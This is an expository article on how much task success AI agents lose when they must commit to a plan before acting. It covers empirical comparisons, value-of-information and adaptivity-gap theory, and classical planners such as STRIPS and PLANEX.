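# The capability cost of requiring agents to commit to plans before acting

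## What does it mean to commit to a plan before acting, and how is the cost measured?

An AI agent commits to a plan when it writes down the steps of a task before taking the first one and then keeps to them, whatever it finds. The alternative is to choose each step after seeing the result of the last. Early commitment lets a person check the plan before the agent acts, and it makes the agent cheaper to run and harder to hijack. But the plan depends on what the planner knew at the start, which may turn out to be wrong. Researchers can measure how much this reduces task success, although many published comparisons measure it together with other effects.

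Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI model that decides how to reach the user's goal. The agent makes a plan, takes an action, checks the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or has to ask a person. An action is usually a call to a tool, such as a calendar, an email account or a web browser. An observation is what the action returns, such as a list of appointments, a web page or an error message. The model runs within a harness, a set of instructions and guardrails that often includes a limit on the number of steps. A system that only follows a fixed script is not an agent under this definition, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls it a "workflow". Research on planning mostly uses "agent" for both.

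Most reactive agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (2022) introduced. A language model writes a short thought about what to do next, calls a tool, reads the result and writes the next thought. Each action requires at least one call to the model, and the model never has to plan the whole task.

A plan-then-execute agent has a planner, which writes the complete plan, and an executor, which carries it out. The planner is typically a large model, according to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), and the plan may be a numbered list, a structured file or a graph showing which steps depend on which. The executor can be a few lines of ordinary code, a small model, or a full reactive agent that works on one step at a time. In practice, similar labels are also used for agents that replan. The "plan-and-execute" design in LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute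 Agents* (2024), for example, calls the planner again after execution and lets it write a follow-up plan.

### Degrees of commitment

Several arrangements fall between the fixed script and the reactive loop, and a small office task shows how they differ. A user tells an assistant, "move my Thursday meeting with Ana to a time we are both free, and book a room". The user does not know that their usual room is taken at the new time, or that Ana is away for two weeks. Ana's calendar shows her absence as an all-day note with no appointments, so software that searches only for appointments will count her as free.

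The strictest form of commitment is a fixed list of steps with fixed arguments, which are the details a tool needs, such as a time or the name of a room. The plan might be to move the meeting to Friday at ten, book the usual room for then, and email Ana. The planner chose the time before opening either calendar, so it is a guess. The booking system rejects the request for the room, and the calendar accepts the new time even though Ana is away that day. Either problem breaks the task, but only the first produces an error.

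A looser plan fixes the steps but leaves some arguments blank until run time. For example, a plan to move a meeting might be to read both calendars, find the first hour when both people are free, list the rooms free at that hour, move the meeting, and book the first room listed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss. It plans one call to read the calendar and another to send an email whose body is still empty. LangChain describes ReWOO, a system that numbers the result of each step so that later steps can refer to it. Asked for statistics on the Super Bowl quarterbacks, ReWOO plans a search for the teams, then a step to name the quarterback of the first team "in result 1", and so on, before it has identified the teams.

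With blanks of this kind, the taken room does no harm, because the name of a different room goes into the booking. Ana's absence still makes the task fail if ordinary code fills in the time, since the code only finds that Friday at ten is free. A language model filling in the time may read the note and pick a date after she returns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little with this style of plan if the plan is flexible enough, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what a message or calendar entry contains. The plan needs that flexibility to tell someone's "regular collaborators" about a vacation, for instance, because the planner doesn't yet know who they are or how many emails to send. The researchers are less hopeful about an assistant that manages files, where the right command may depend on the previous command's output.

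A branching plan also states in advance what to do for each anticipated observation. For example, if no room is free, the agent makes the meeting a video call, and if Ana is away, it takes the first shared hour after her return. Such a plan is in effect a computer program. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a planner writes a whole program for an agent that operates a web browser, with branches and loops that depend on checks of what is on the screen, but the planner never sees the results of those checks. Whether a surprise breaks the task therefore depends on the planner's foresight. Most planners would anticipate a taken room, but fewer would anticipate an all-day note, and without a branch for it the meeting still goes to Friday. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) addresses this weakness by generating five plans from the same request and merging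 them into one program that keeps their distinct alternatives. The merged program covers more possibilities, but the planner still cannot see the screen.

An agent may also start with a plan and be allowed to revise it under stated conditions. The baseline agent in *Ego2World* (2026), a set of simulated kitchen tasks built from cooking videos, calls its planner again when a step fails or when the agent has not seen a needed object for more than a set number of steps. The planner keeps the finished steps and rewrites the rest. Under a rule like this, the agent revises its plan when the room booking is rejected and books another room, but Ana's absence does not trigger a revision, because every step succeeds.

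Finally, an agent that chooses step by step commits to nothing in advance. This reactive agent reads Ana's calendar, can notice the note, and then picks a later date or asks the user, so neither surprise has to break the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pattern as short-sighted and liable to get stuck in loops. It recommends the pattern for exploratory work in unknown environments, and plan-and-execute for well-defined tasks with known tools.

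| Degree of commitment | The room is taken | Ana is away |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps, fixed arguments | Breaks the task, with an error | Breaks the task, with no error |
| Fixed steps, arguments filled in at run time | Harmless if the plan looks up free rooms | Breaks the task unless a model fills in the time and reads the note |
| Branching plan | Harmless if the plan has a branch for it | Harmless only if the planner thought of it |
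| Plan revisable on stated conditions | Harmless, since the rejection triggers a revision | Breaks the task if only errors trigger a revision |
| Step-by-step choice | Harmless | Harmless if the model notices the note |

The order runs from less freedom to more, but more freedom need not bring more success. A branching plan with the right branch can handle Ana's absence, while a plan that the agent may revise only after an error cannot. How well the second kind of plan handles surprises depends largely on whether they produce error messages.

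The literature has no standard names for these arrangements. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, divides planning into "global", where the agent makes one plan and never adjusts it, and "iterative". Other papers use "static" and "dynamic", or "predefined" and "sequential", for roughly the same division.

### Why anyone would require it

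When an agent plans before acting, a person can review the plan first. Anthropic built Plan Mode into its coding agent, Claude Code, because users had begun to tune out repeated requests to approve single actions. The mode lets them read, edit and approve the whole plan at once. A plan also makes the agent's behaviour predictable and leaves a record for auditors, which Del Rosario and colleagues consider essential in fields such as finance. Planning first saves money because the large model doesn't have to run after every action. It also gives some protection against prompt injection, which is text planted in data the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. If the planner finishes before the agent reads any outside data, planted text cannot add a step to the plan, although it can still change the content of an email that the plan already includes.

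### Commitment cost

The commitment cost is the task success that an agent loses because its plan may not change. To measure it, an experimenter runs the same tasks twice, with the same model, tools and budget, once allowing the agent to change its plan and once forbidding it:

commitment cost = success rate with a changeable plan − success rate with a fixed plan

The loss from committing to a plan can be reported as the drop in success rate, in percentage points, or as the share of success retained, which is the success rate with a fixed plan divided by the rate with a revisable one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of plan using the same models, tools and execution budgets. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 63.3% of the time when it could revise the remaining plan after each step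 and 55.6% when it could not. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 4.8%. The drop was 7.7 points on ALFWorld and only half a point on Mind2Web, but the shares retained were similar, at 88% and 91%. When agents rarely succeed on a benchmark, the drop in points will look small however much commitment hurts performance. The half-point drop on Mind2Web is also no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

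The capability cost can be negative, meaning that the agent performs better when it commits to a plan. A real model that is free to reconsider may revise a good plan into a worse one, whereas an ideal decision-maker never loses by having that freedom because it can ignore what it sees. With Gemma-4-26B on Mind2Web, Oota and colleagues recorded 14.7% for fixed plans and 11.4% for revisable ones.

The natural comparison for a fixed plan is the same kind of plan with permission to change it. A reactive agent with no plan is a poorer reference, because writing a plan has effects of its own. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) ran 40 customer-service and office tasks with and without a supplied plan, for a total of 1,080 runs. The plan stayed in view but did not bind the agent, so the results describe the effect of having a plan to read. Success changed by between −19.4 and +8.3 points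 relative to no plan, and the uncertainty ranges for the customer-service tasks all included zero. The no-plan condition was itself unstable. When the experimenters reversed the list of a customer's orders or reservations, agents became 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to open a given record first.

### What else gets into the number

Differences in prompts and training are the most common confounders when measuring the cost of commitment. In *HiPER* (2026), an untrained small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 8.3% of ALFWorld tasks under a ReAct prompt and 2.9% under a plan-and-execute prompt. After reinforcement learning on the format, the planning prompt scored higher, by 13.1 points with one standard training method, so the effect of the same prompt change depended on the model's training. Reactive agents are also sensitive to prompts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for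 Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced much of ReAct's success on such tasks to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the problem at hand. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) reports 53.9% success on a set of web tasks with replanning, 10.3 points above its static plan, which therefore retained 81% of the success. But the planner that could replan had received extra training data for that purpose, which may account for part of the gap.

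It is hard to give agents that replan and agents with fixed plans equal budgets, because a budget has several parts, such as steps and model calls. In *AEROS* (2026), a robot that replanned after every step took 4.4 steps per trial and called its planner five times, while a robot with a static plan took 3.7 steps and called its planner once. An equal limit on steps would still allow very different numbers of model calls. A limit can also cut a long plan short. In the household tasks of Oota and colleagues, agents with fixed plans completed every planned step within the budget in only 54 to 73% of cases, so some of the failures may reflect the limit more than the inability to revise the plan.

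Comparing an agent that gets several attempts with one that gets a single attempt creates a larger distortion. Researchers write pass@1 for the success rate on a single attempt and pass@k for the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with three tasks run five times each. If one task succeeds twice and the others never do, the ordinary success rate is 2 in 15, or 13%, while the share solved at least once is 33%. An agent that tries several plans and keeps the best result gets part of this advantage. One such agent in the study by Oota and colleagues reached 91.8% on ALFWorld, against 55.6% for a single fixed plan with the same model, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole gap to commitment. In the study's own control, choosing the best of three single-run planning styles for each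 task with hindsight gave 89.8%, while running one of those styles three times gave 96.3%.

Retries can also hide a drop in capability altogether. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that planned all the way to the goal on assumed facts with agents that planned only as far as they could see. Both could replan after a rejected action, up to a limit, and their success rates were similar. But the agents that assumed too much made more failed attempts, which matters when a failed attempt does damage.

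In the same study, Huang and colleagues removed surprises by giving the agents the full floor plan of the building they had to search. The two approaches then mostly scored the same, and the remaining differences came from prompts, randomness and one bookkeeping error. A fixed plan does little harm when the environment matches it. *AEROS*, by contrast, made one alignment step fail 30% of the time. The static plan succeeded in 70 of 100 trials and the replanning robot in all 100. This 30-point cost is real, but it almost exactly matches the failure rate chosen for the experiment, and a different rate would have given a different cost. A commitment cost is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how often the tasks depart from what the planner could have known.

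Other plans are called "fixed" even though the executor adapts them as it acts. The static plans of Zambrano and colleagues, whether written as a list of subgoals, a checklist, pseudocode or a narrative, give only high-level guidance. The executor picks every click after looking at the current page, so it still makes many reactive choices. *DynaHarness* (2026), a study of robot agents, has a more careful fixed-plan condition, which uses the same model, inputs and success checks as the full system but switches off all replanning. Even there, the robot could retry a failed step and replay the plan, and it replayed the plan 230 times. Repeating a step leaves the plan unchanged but rescues some runs that would count as failures under a stricter reading of commitment.

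Agents that are only given a plan in their prompt often depart from it. Oota and colleagues gave plans to a ReAct-style executor and checked whether it carried out the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. They tested three models on each of three benchmarks. In eight of the nine pairings, 22% to 45% of runs followed the plan, and in the ninth, 12% did. Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, 37% to 50% of runs followed plans of four or five steps, compared with 5% to 21% for plans of six or seven. The check is rough because it agreed only modestly with human annotators, about as well as they agreed with each other. Still, an experiment that asks an agent to follow a plan without enforcing it will in many runs be measuring a reactive agent.

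## How much can a fixed plan lose in principle?

For an ideal decision-maker, the commitment cost is never negative. A fixed plan loses nothing in some tasks and almost everything in others. Mathematicians have proved limits on the loss for a few families of problems.

### The value of an observation

Suppose an agent has to choose an action a, and the result has a utility U, which in the simplest case is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The utility depends on facts that the agent does not know. If the agent chooses straight away, the best it can expect is max_a E(U | a), the highest expected utility among the available actions. If it makes an observation o first, it can pick the best action for whatever it sees. Averaged over the possible observations, that is worth E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)], which is at least as much:

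E_o[max_a E(U | a, o)] ≥ max_a E(U | a)

Whatever the agent observes, it can still take the action that seemed best before looking, so the best action after looking must be at least as good. Averaged over the possible observations, the original action's expected utility is the same as it was before looking, so choosing after looking has at least as high an expected utility as choosing before.

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967, but the idea is older. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces it to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

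The difference between the two sides is the value of the information. It is zero when one action remains the best choice after every possible observation. Suppose exactly one of two meeting rooms is free on Friday, with a 70% chance that it is the usual one. The best fixed plan is to book the usual room, which succeeds 70% of the time. An agent that checks the booking system first always succeeds, so the value of checking is 30 percentage points. If the agent can instead only ask a colleague who is right 60% of the time, and the colleague says the other room is free, the chance that the usual room is free falls from 70% to 61%, so it is still the better choice. The agent books the usual room whatever the colleague says, so the answer has no value even though it carries some information.

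The same reasoning applies to a task with many steps. A fixed plan sets every action in advance, while a reactive agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. The reactive agent could ignore those results and follow the best fixed plan, so the best reactive policy does at least as well. The gap between the two is the value of the information that arrives during execution.

The inequality assumes that looking is free and changes nothing that matters. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives an example where this fails, from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. If looking has a cost, the agent should subtract it from the value of the information, and a fixed plan is better when the cost exceeds that value. For a language-model agent, the cost includes the money and time spent on another call to the model.

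### Retries and searches

A small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long task. Suppose a task has twenty necessary steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability 0.95. If the agent can't recover from a failure, it completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If it can see when a step has failed and retry it once with the same chance of success, each step fails with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, so the task succeeds with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 95%. Even a single retry for the whole task, used on whichever step fails first, would raise the success rate from 36% to 72%.

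The ratio between the two success rates is 1.05 to the power of the number of steps, so it grows as tasks get longer. At twenty steps the agent with retries succeeds 2.7 times as often. At a hundred steps it succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the agent without retries, a ratio of more than 130.

A fixed plan can avoid some of this loss. If the steps are safe to repeat, the plan can include each of them twice. It then also succeeds 95% of the time, but takes 40 actions instead of about 21. Repeating a step is harmless when it saves a file, but not when it sends a payment. Retries also help less when failures have a lasting cause. If a second attempt works only half the time, the success rate with retries drops from 95% to 60%, and if it never works, the rate is back at 36%. For example, a booking system that rejects a request for a taken room will reject it again, so the agent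 needs a different step.

A search can produce a larger loss with far fewer steps. Suppose a file is equally likely to be in any of m folders. A plan that commits to one folder in advance succeeds with probability 1/m, while an agent that looks up the file's location first always succeeds. With a hundred folders, the rates are 1% and 100%, and the ratio between them grows without limit as folders are added. In general, then, a fixed plan is not guaranteed any minimum share of the success rate that an agent could achieve by looking first.

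The plan in this example fails because it fixes the name of the folder. A plan that fixed only the steps and left the folder unspecified, such as "search for the file, then open the folder that the search returned", would succeed every time. But fixing the steps still causes a loss when the observation should determine which kind of step comes next, such as whether to edit the file, ask for access to it or restore it from a backup.

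### Problems where the loss has a limit

For some families of problems, the best fixed plan is guaranteed a minimum share of the expected value of the best adaptive policy, which can use each result before making its next choice. The usual measure is the adaptivity gap, which *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) defines as the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best fixed plan's. A gap of 4 means that the best fixed plan always keeps at least a quarter of the value, and a gap of 1 means that it loses nothing.

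The problem is to pack a knapsack of limited capacity from a set of items. Each item has a known value and a random size, and the sizes are independent. The packer learns an item's size only by inserting it and cannot take it out again. The process stops when an item doesn't fit, and that item adds no value. A fixed plan is an order in which to insert the items. The same mathematics applies to scheduling jobs of uncertain length before a deadline.

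One of their small examples, restated as jobs to complete within an hour, shows how adapting helps. Each job is worth one point. Job A takes 12 or 36 minutes with equal probability, job B always takes 48, and job C takes 24 or 54 with equal probability. The best fixed order completes 1.5 jobs on average. One such order is A then B, where B fits only if A takes 12 minutes. An adaptive worker also starts with A, but does B next only if A took 12 minutes. If A took 36, the worker tries C instead, which has an even chance of fitting into the remaining 24. This completes 1.75 jobs on average, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed is 7/6.

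Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 4 for any set of items. The proof sets the knapsack's capacity to 1 and counts any larger size as exactly 1. An item's "mass" is its expected size under this rule. The counted sizes of the items a policy tries to insert add up to at most 2, because everything before the last item fits within the capacity and the last item adds at most 1. The policy also has to pick each item before it learns the size, so it can't select for items that turn out small. The expected total mass of the items it tries therefore equals the expected total of their counted sizes, which is at most 2 however the policy adapts.

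This limits what an adaptive policy can earn to the value of the best fractional packing of a knapsack of capacity 2. A fixed order can earn a constant share of that value by taking the items with the most value per unit of mass first, with a precaution against leaving out one large, valuable item. An adaptive policy can therefore earn at most 32/7, or about 4.57, times as much as the best fixed order. A more careful version of the argument lowers this factor to 4. It uses a quantity B, computed from the values and masses, such that no adaptive policy earns more than 2B and a simple fixed policy earns at least B/2.

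Nobody knows whether the worst-case gap is that large. *Stochastic Knapsack* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives instances where the gap is 1 + 1/e, or about 1.37, so the worst case is between 1.37 and 4. In a harsher version, where overflowing the knapsack loses everything collected so far, the paper puts the worst case between 2 and 8.47. An example is a drone that loses its samples if its battery dies before it gets home. A fixed plan sets the stopping point in advance, so the drone can't turn back earlier if the battery drains faster than expected.

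A single look at the knapsack can recover some of this loss. In the harsher version, Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that a policy with one look earns at most 1 + ln 2 (about 1.69) times as much as the best policy with none, and that some instances reach this limit. In other instances, a policy that can look at any time still earns at least 1.18 times as much as one limited to a single look. This suggests that one or two well-placed checkpoints may help an agent much more than their share of the steps would imply, although the proof covers only knapsack problems.

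The other main result concerns problems with diminishing returns, or submodularity, where adding an element to a larger collection helps no more than adding it to a smaller one. Sensors that cover overlapping areas are an example. In *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, which builds on earlier work with Amin Saberi, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009) assume that an extra element never reduces the total value, that each element's contribution is uncertain and independent of the others, and that the constraint is of a standard type, such as a limit on how many elements the policy may choose. Under these assumptions, the adaptivity gap is exactly e/(e−1), about 1.58, so the best fixed selection always keeps at least 63% of the adaptive value.

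The paper's worst-case example resembles the retry calculation. There are m targets, each attempt at a target succeeds with probability 1/m, and the budget allows m² attempts. The best fixed plan makes m attempts at each target. With 20 targets, it misses each one with probability 0.95²⁰, so it reaches 64% of them on average. An adaptive policy moves on as soon as an attempt succeeds and uses the attempts it saves on targets that take more than m. It reaches about 91% with the same budget. As m grows, the adaptive policy's share approaches 100% and the fixed plan's approaches 63%.

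To prove that the best fixed plan loses at most 1/e, or 37%, of the best adaptive policy's value, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh start from that policy and record the probability that it chooses each element. They compare it with a plan that includes each element at random with the same probability, regardless of what the others contribute. If the plan adds elements gradually at those rates, diminishing returns ensure that its value grows at a rate at least equal to the remaining gap between its value and the adaptive policy's. The gap therefore shrinks at least exponentially, and at most 1/e of it remains at the end. A rounding step then turns the random plan into a definite selection that satisfies the constraint and is worth at least as much.

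These guarantees depend heavily on independence. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give a counterexample that works like the file in the folders. One element is a pointer that reveals which of n others holds a large prize, and the policy may choose only two elements. An adaptive policy reads the pointer and takes the prize, while a fixed plan has to guess, so the gap is at least n/2. In *The benefit of adaptivity in the stochastic knapsack problem* (2013), the item sizes all depend on one shared unknown. The gap grows only logarithmically if item sizes tend to rise with the unknown and its possible values are equally likely, but it can grow linearly if only one of these assumptions holds.

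Independence is not always enough either. If the effort of each attempt counts against the reward and one success is enough, an adaptive agent can stop after the first success, while a fixed plan makes every attempt it lists. When an attempt succeeds with probability p, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh can set the effort per attempt so that the gap approaches 1/p. At p = 0.1, the adaptive agent then gets about ten times the value of the best fixed plan. More complicated constraints also weaken the guarantees. When items draw on d separate resources at once, the gap can grow in proportion to the square root of d but no faster, according to a talk abstract published by Microsoft on joint work with Dean and Goemans. *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) constructs problems that restrict which elements a policy may test. As layers are added to the construction, the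 adaptive value rises and the value of every fixed policy falls towards zero.

Most office and web tasks for agents fall outside the favourable cases. One hidden fact, such as a colleague's two-week absence, can affect many steps at once, which violates independence. A benchmark that gives credit only for completed tasks also violates diminishing returns, because the earlier steps earn nothing until the last one is done. The bounds apply better to work with partial credit, such as collecting as many relevant documents as possible from separate sources. A fixed plan for that task should lose at most a moderate share of the value.

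### What branches recover and what they cost

A branching plan can recover the loss without replanning during execution. *Probabilistic Planning with Information Gathering and Contingent Execution* (Draper, Hanks and Weld, 1994) describes a factory robot that has to paint a widget, ship it if it is sound or reject it if it is flawed, and notify the supervisor. The widget has a 30% chance of being flawed. Every flawed widget starts with a visible blemish, and an inspection detects a blemish 90% of the time. The best plan without an inspection assumes that the widget is sound and succeeds 70% of the time. A plan that inspects first and then branches succeeds 97% of the time, failing only when the widget is flawed and the inspection misses the blemish. If painting also fails 5% of the time, the success rates fall to 66.5% and 92.2%.

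The inspection has to come before the painting, because paint covers the blemish but leaves the flaw. The planner C-Buridan derives this order from its description of the actions. A planner with a worse model of the world could put the inspection after the painting and produce a branch that never helps.

Observations have no value in a plan that cannot branch on them. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (Meuleau and Smith, 2012) uses a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 6 points and opening the wrong one loses 10, so a blind guess loses 2 points on average. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The best fixed plan is to listen at every step and never open a door, because listening loses the fewest points. Over two steps, this plan loses 2 points. With one branch, the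 agent can listen and then open the door that seems safe, which earns 2.6 points on average.

If k independent yes/no facts are unknown when the planner starts, there are 2ᵏ combinations, and a tree-shaped plan may need a separate path for each. Ten unknowns can give up to 1,024 paths, and twenty can give more than a million. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) says that complete plans of this kind can be "prohibitively large for problems of practical interest". Each path may still be short. Komarnitsky and Shani (2016), in *Computing Contingent Plans Using Online Replanning*, point out that this is common in standard test problems, where the goal is easy to reach from any one starting state but the tree that covers all of them is exponentially large.

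Plans can be much smaller when their branches rejoin. In the widget plan, the robot notifies the supervisor after either shipping or rejecting the widget, so the planner writes that step once. If an agent can deal with each unknown separately and then return to the main line, k unknowns require only k branch points. Twenty yes-or-no unknowns then need forty short alternatives instead of about a million complete paths. If the answer to an early question matters again later, the plan has to keep the paths apart or store the answer.

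A knapsack problem from Dean and colleagues shows how much the size of a policy can depend on how it is stored. Half of the items are of type A and half of type B. As long as both types are available, the best policy inserts a type A item when the remaining capacity is odd and a type B item when it is even. For 20 items, this policy has at least 184,756 endpoints when stored as a tree, but a program that tracks the remaining capacity can express it as a single rule inside a loop.

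Komarnitsky and Shani automate part of this saving. Their planner builds the tree one branch at a time and checks whether a plan it has already written would also work from the current point. If so, it links to that plan instead of writing another. The check works only when the hidden facts stay the same during execution and do not alter the effects of actions. A replanning agent can also skip the full tree and plan only for the observations that occur. But it must be free to pause and plan again, and it may be unable to undo an early mistake if the environment has dead ends.

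A compromise is to limit the number of branches. Meuleau and Smith, who worked at NASA, compute the best plan with at most k branch points. When k is zero, this is the best fixed plan, and with no limit it is the best possible policy. They had in mind the daily plan for a Mars rover, which scientists and mission staff had to be able to read and modify, and which engineers had to simulate in detail in limited time. The plan also had to fit within the rover's storage and its radio link to Earth. The value of the best plan never falls as k increases, and the planner can use its few branches for the observations that matter most. Finding those branches is computationally hard, as is finding the best plan with no observations.

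Letting branches rejoin makes a plan shorter but does not reduce the number of ways it can run. A program with twenty yes/no checks can have up to about a million possible runs. A person can read it in a minute and approve every line, yet may miss that two branches, each harmless alone, do damage together. How easy a branching plan is to review therefore depends on how much its branches interact, as well as on its length.

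Adding branches to a plan does not help with events the planner did not foresee. If each of twenty steps has a 2% chance of such an event, about a third of runs will meet at least one. The tree covers every case only if the planner's list of possible observations is complete, which is a reasonable assumption for a puzzle with two doors but not for the open web.

### Agents that use observations badly

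These comparisons are all between the best possible adaptive policy and the best possible fixed plan. They assume, as Skyrms makes explicit, that the agent expects to update its beliefs correctly after it looks and then choose the best action given those beliefs. He imagines a "compulsive loser" who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst available option. This person would do better not to look, as would someone who expects a captor to tamper with their mind so that they believe the opposite of what they observe.

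Under some theories of rational choice, even a careful reasoner may have reason to refuse free information. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, who have a range of probabilities for an event instead of a single number. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it would indicate about the world. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars behind. An evidential agent would refuse a free look inside the box, because it knows that it would take everything after looking and that this would be a sign that the box is empty.

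For language-model agents, ordinary errors of judgement matter more than these cases. For example, an agent may abandon a sound plan because a tool returned an ambiguous message. Suppose the original plan is right in 90% of tasks, so an agent that always follows it succeeds 90% of the time. A second agent, which can revise the plan, succeeds in half of the tasks where the plan was wrong, but abandons the plan and fails in 15% of the tasks where it was right. Its success rate is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 81.5%, which is 8.5 percentage points lower than the first agent's. Errors like this could explain the lower score of Gemma-4-26B with revisable plans on Mind2Web, though this can't be confirmed from the success rates alone.

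The break-even point depends on how likely the plan was to be right. If q is that probability and r is the share of bad plans that the agent rescues, revision helps only if the agent ruins less than r(1 − q)/q of the good ones. If r is one half, that limit is 50% when q is 0.5, 5.6% when q is 0.9, and 0.5% when q is 0.99. An agent with mediocre judgement can therefore gain from revising its plans in an unfamiliar environment, where plans are more often wrong, and lose from it in a routine one.

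## What did classical planning research learn about fixed plans?

Automated planning is the branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions from a description of the world. Researchers began with problems where following a fixed plan puts an agent at no disadvantage, then dropped the assumptions that made this true. They found that an agent can recover from many surprises by planning again, if it can still reach the goal.

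### Where a fixed plan loses nothing

A classical planning problem has a known starting state, a goal, and a set of actions whose effects are certain. Nothing changes unless the agent changes it. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how STRIPS, an early planner for such problems, was used to control a mobile robot. Each STRIPS action description lists the conditions that must hold beforehand and the statements that the action makes true or false.

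In one STRIPS example, the robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS works backwards from the goal. Pushing the box through the door would put it in room 1, but the robot has to be in room 2 to push it. The robot can get there by going through the door, which it can do immediately. The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box into room 1.

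Under the classical assumptions, a planner can calculate before the robot moves what state the world will be in after each step. Observations would only confirm the calculation, so the value of information is zero. A reactive agent has no advantage here, because it could have made all its choices at the start.

The same three researchers suggested in *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972) that people might one day call such plans "simple". In these plans, a single robot carries out a linear sequence of actions to reach a single goal in a static environment.

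### How Shakey checked its plan

*Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from 1966 to 1972. Shakey had touch sensors, a television camera and a bar for pushing boxes, and it worked in seven rooms with eight doors. The assumptions of classical planning regularly failed there because actions did not always achieve their purpose, sensor data could be wrong, and small mechanical errors added up.

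Planning again after every step would have solved many of these problems, but STRIPS took about three minutes to produce a four-step plan and fourteen minutes for a seven-step one. Fikes and his colleagues judged replanning at every step "too costly" and instead wrote PLANEX, a program that monitors the plan as the robot carries it out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had described a first version.

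PLANEX uses a triangle table, which records the conditions each step needs and where each condition comes from. Here is a table for a three-step plan to move the robot from room 1 to room 2 through a closed door. It uses the researchers' action descriptions and leaves out conditions that never change, such as which rooms the door connects. The door-opening action existed only in the planner's model because the real Shakey had no routine for it.

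| | True at the start | Made true by step 1 | Made true by step 2 | Made true by step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (go to the door) needs | Robot in room 1 | | | |
| Step 2 (open the door) needs | Door closed | Robot next to door | | |
| Step 3 (go through) needs | Robot in room 1 | Robot next to door | Door open | |
| The goal needs | | | | Robot in room 2 |

PLANEX checks whether the robot can continue from a given step by collecting the conditions that this step, the later steps and the goal need, except those that the steps will bring about themselves. For step 2, for example, the robot must be in room 1 and next to the door, and the door must be closed. The door doesn't have to be open yet, because step 2 will open it.

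PLANEX starts from the end of the plan and works backwards, acting on the first check that succeeds:

1. If the robot is in room 2, stop.
2. If the robot is in room 1 next to the open door, go through it.
3. If the robot is in room 1 next to the closed door, open it.
4. If the robot is in room 1 and the door is closed, go to the door.
5. Otherwise, ask STRIPS for a new plan.

The robot repeats these checks after every action. If its wheels slip and it stops short of the door, it heads for the door again. If someone opens the door while the robot is standing next to it, the robot skips the opening step. If someone carries the robot into room 2, it stops.

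Now suppose someone opens the door while the robot is still on the other side of the room. None of the first four checks succeeds, so PLANEX calls the planner. Skipping step 2 would have been enough, but PLANEX can only resume the plan at some step and run every step after it. Fikes and his colleagues note that a new plan is usually a short sequence that gets the robot back to a point where the old plan applies.

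PLANEX can also change the details of a step. Before execution, the system replaces many of the specific rooms, doors and boxes in the plan with blanks. If the door from the second room to the third is locked, PLANEX may be able to fill in the blanks differently and send the robot through a fourth room. The kinds of action stay the same, as in the office plans that leave a time or a room to fill in at run time.

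This design avoids much of the capability loss from committing to a plan, with very little replanning, but it works only for conditions that the planner recorded. In the Ana example, the table might list an hour without appointments as the condition for moving the meeting. Ana's calendar would meet that condition even though she is absent. If the plan is only a numbered list of steps, the executor has even less to check, because the list omits the purpose of each step.

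Later researchers extended the idea. *Triangle Tables* (Nilsson, 1985) proposed the tables as the basis of a general language for programming robots. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) showed how to tell whether a plan that leaves the order of some steps open is still usable. Such a plan represents many possible sequences, so it can still work after some surprises that would make a single fixed sequence fail.

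### Plans for an uncertain world

PLANEX deals with surprises after they occur, but a planner can also prepare for them in advance. Conformant planning looks for one sequence of actions that reaches the goal without any observations along the way, for every possible starting state and every possible outcome of the actions. Contingent planning looks for a branching plan.

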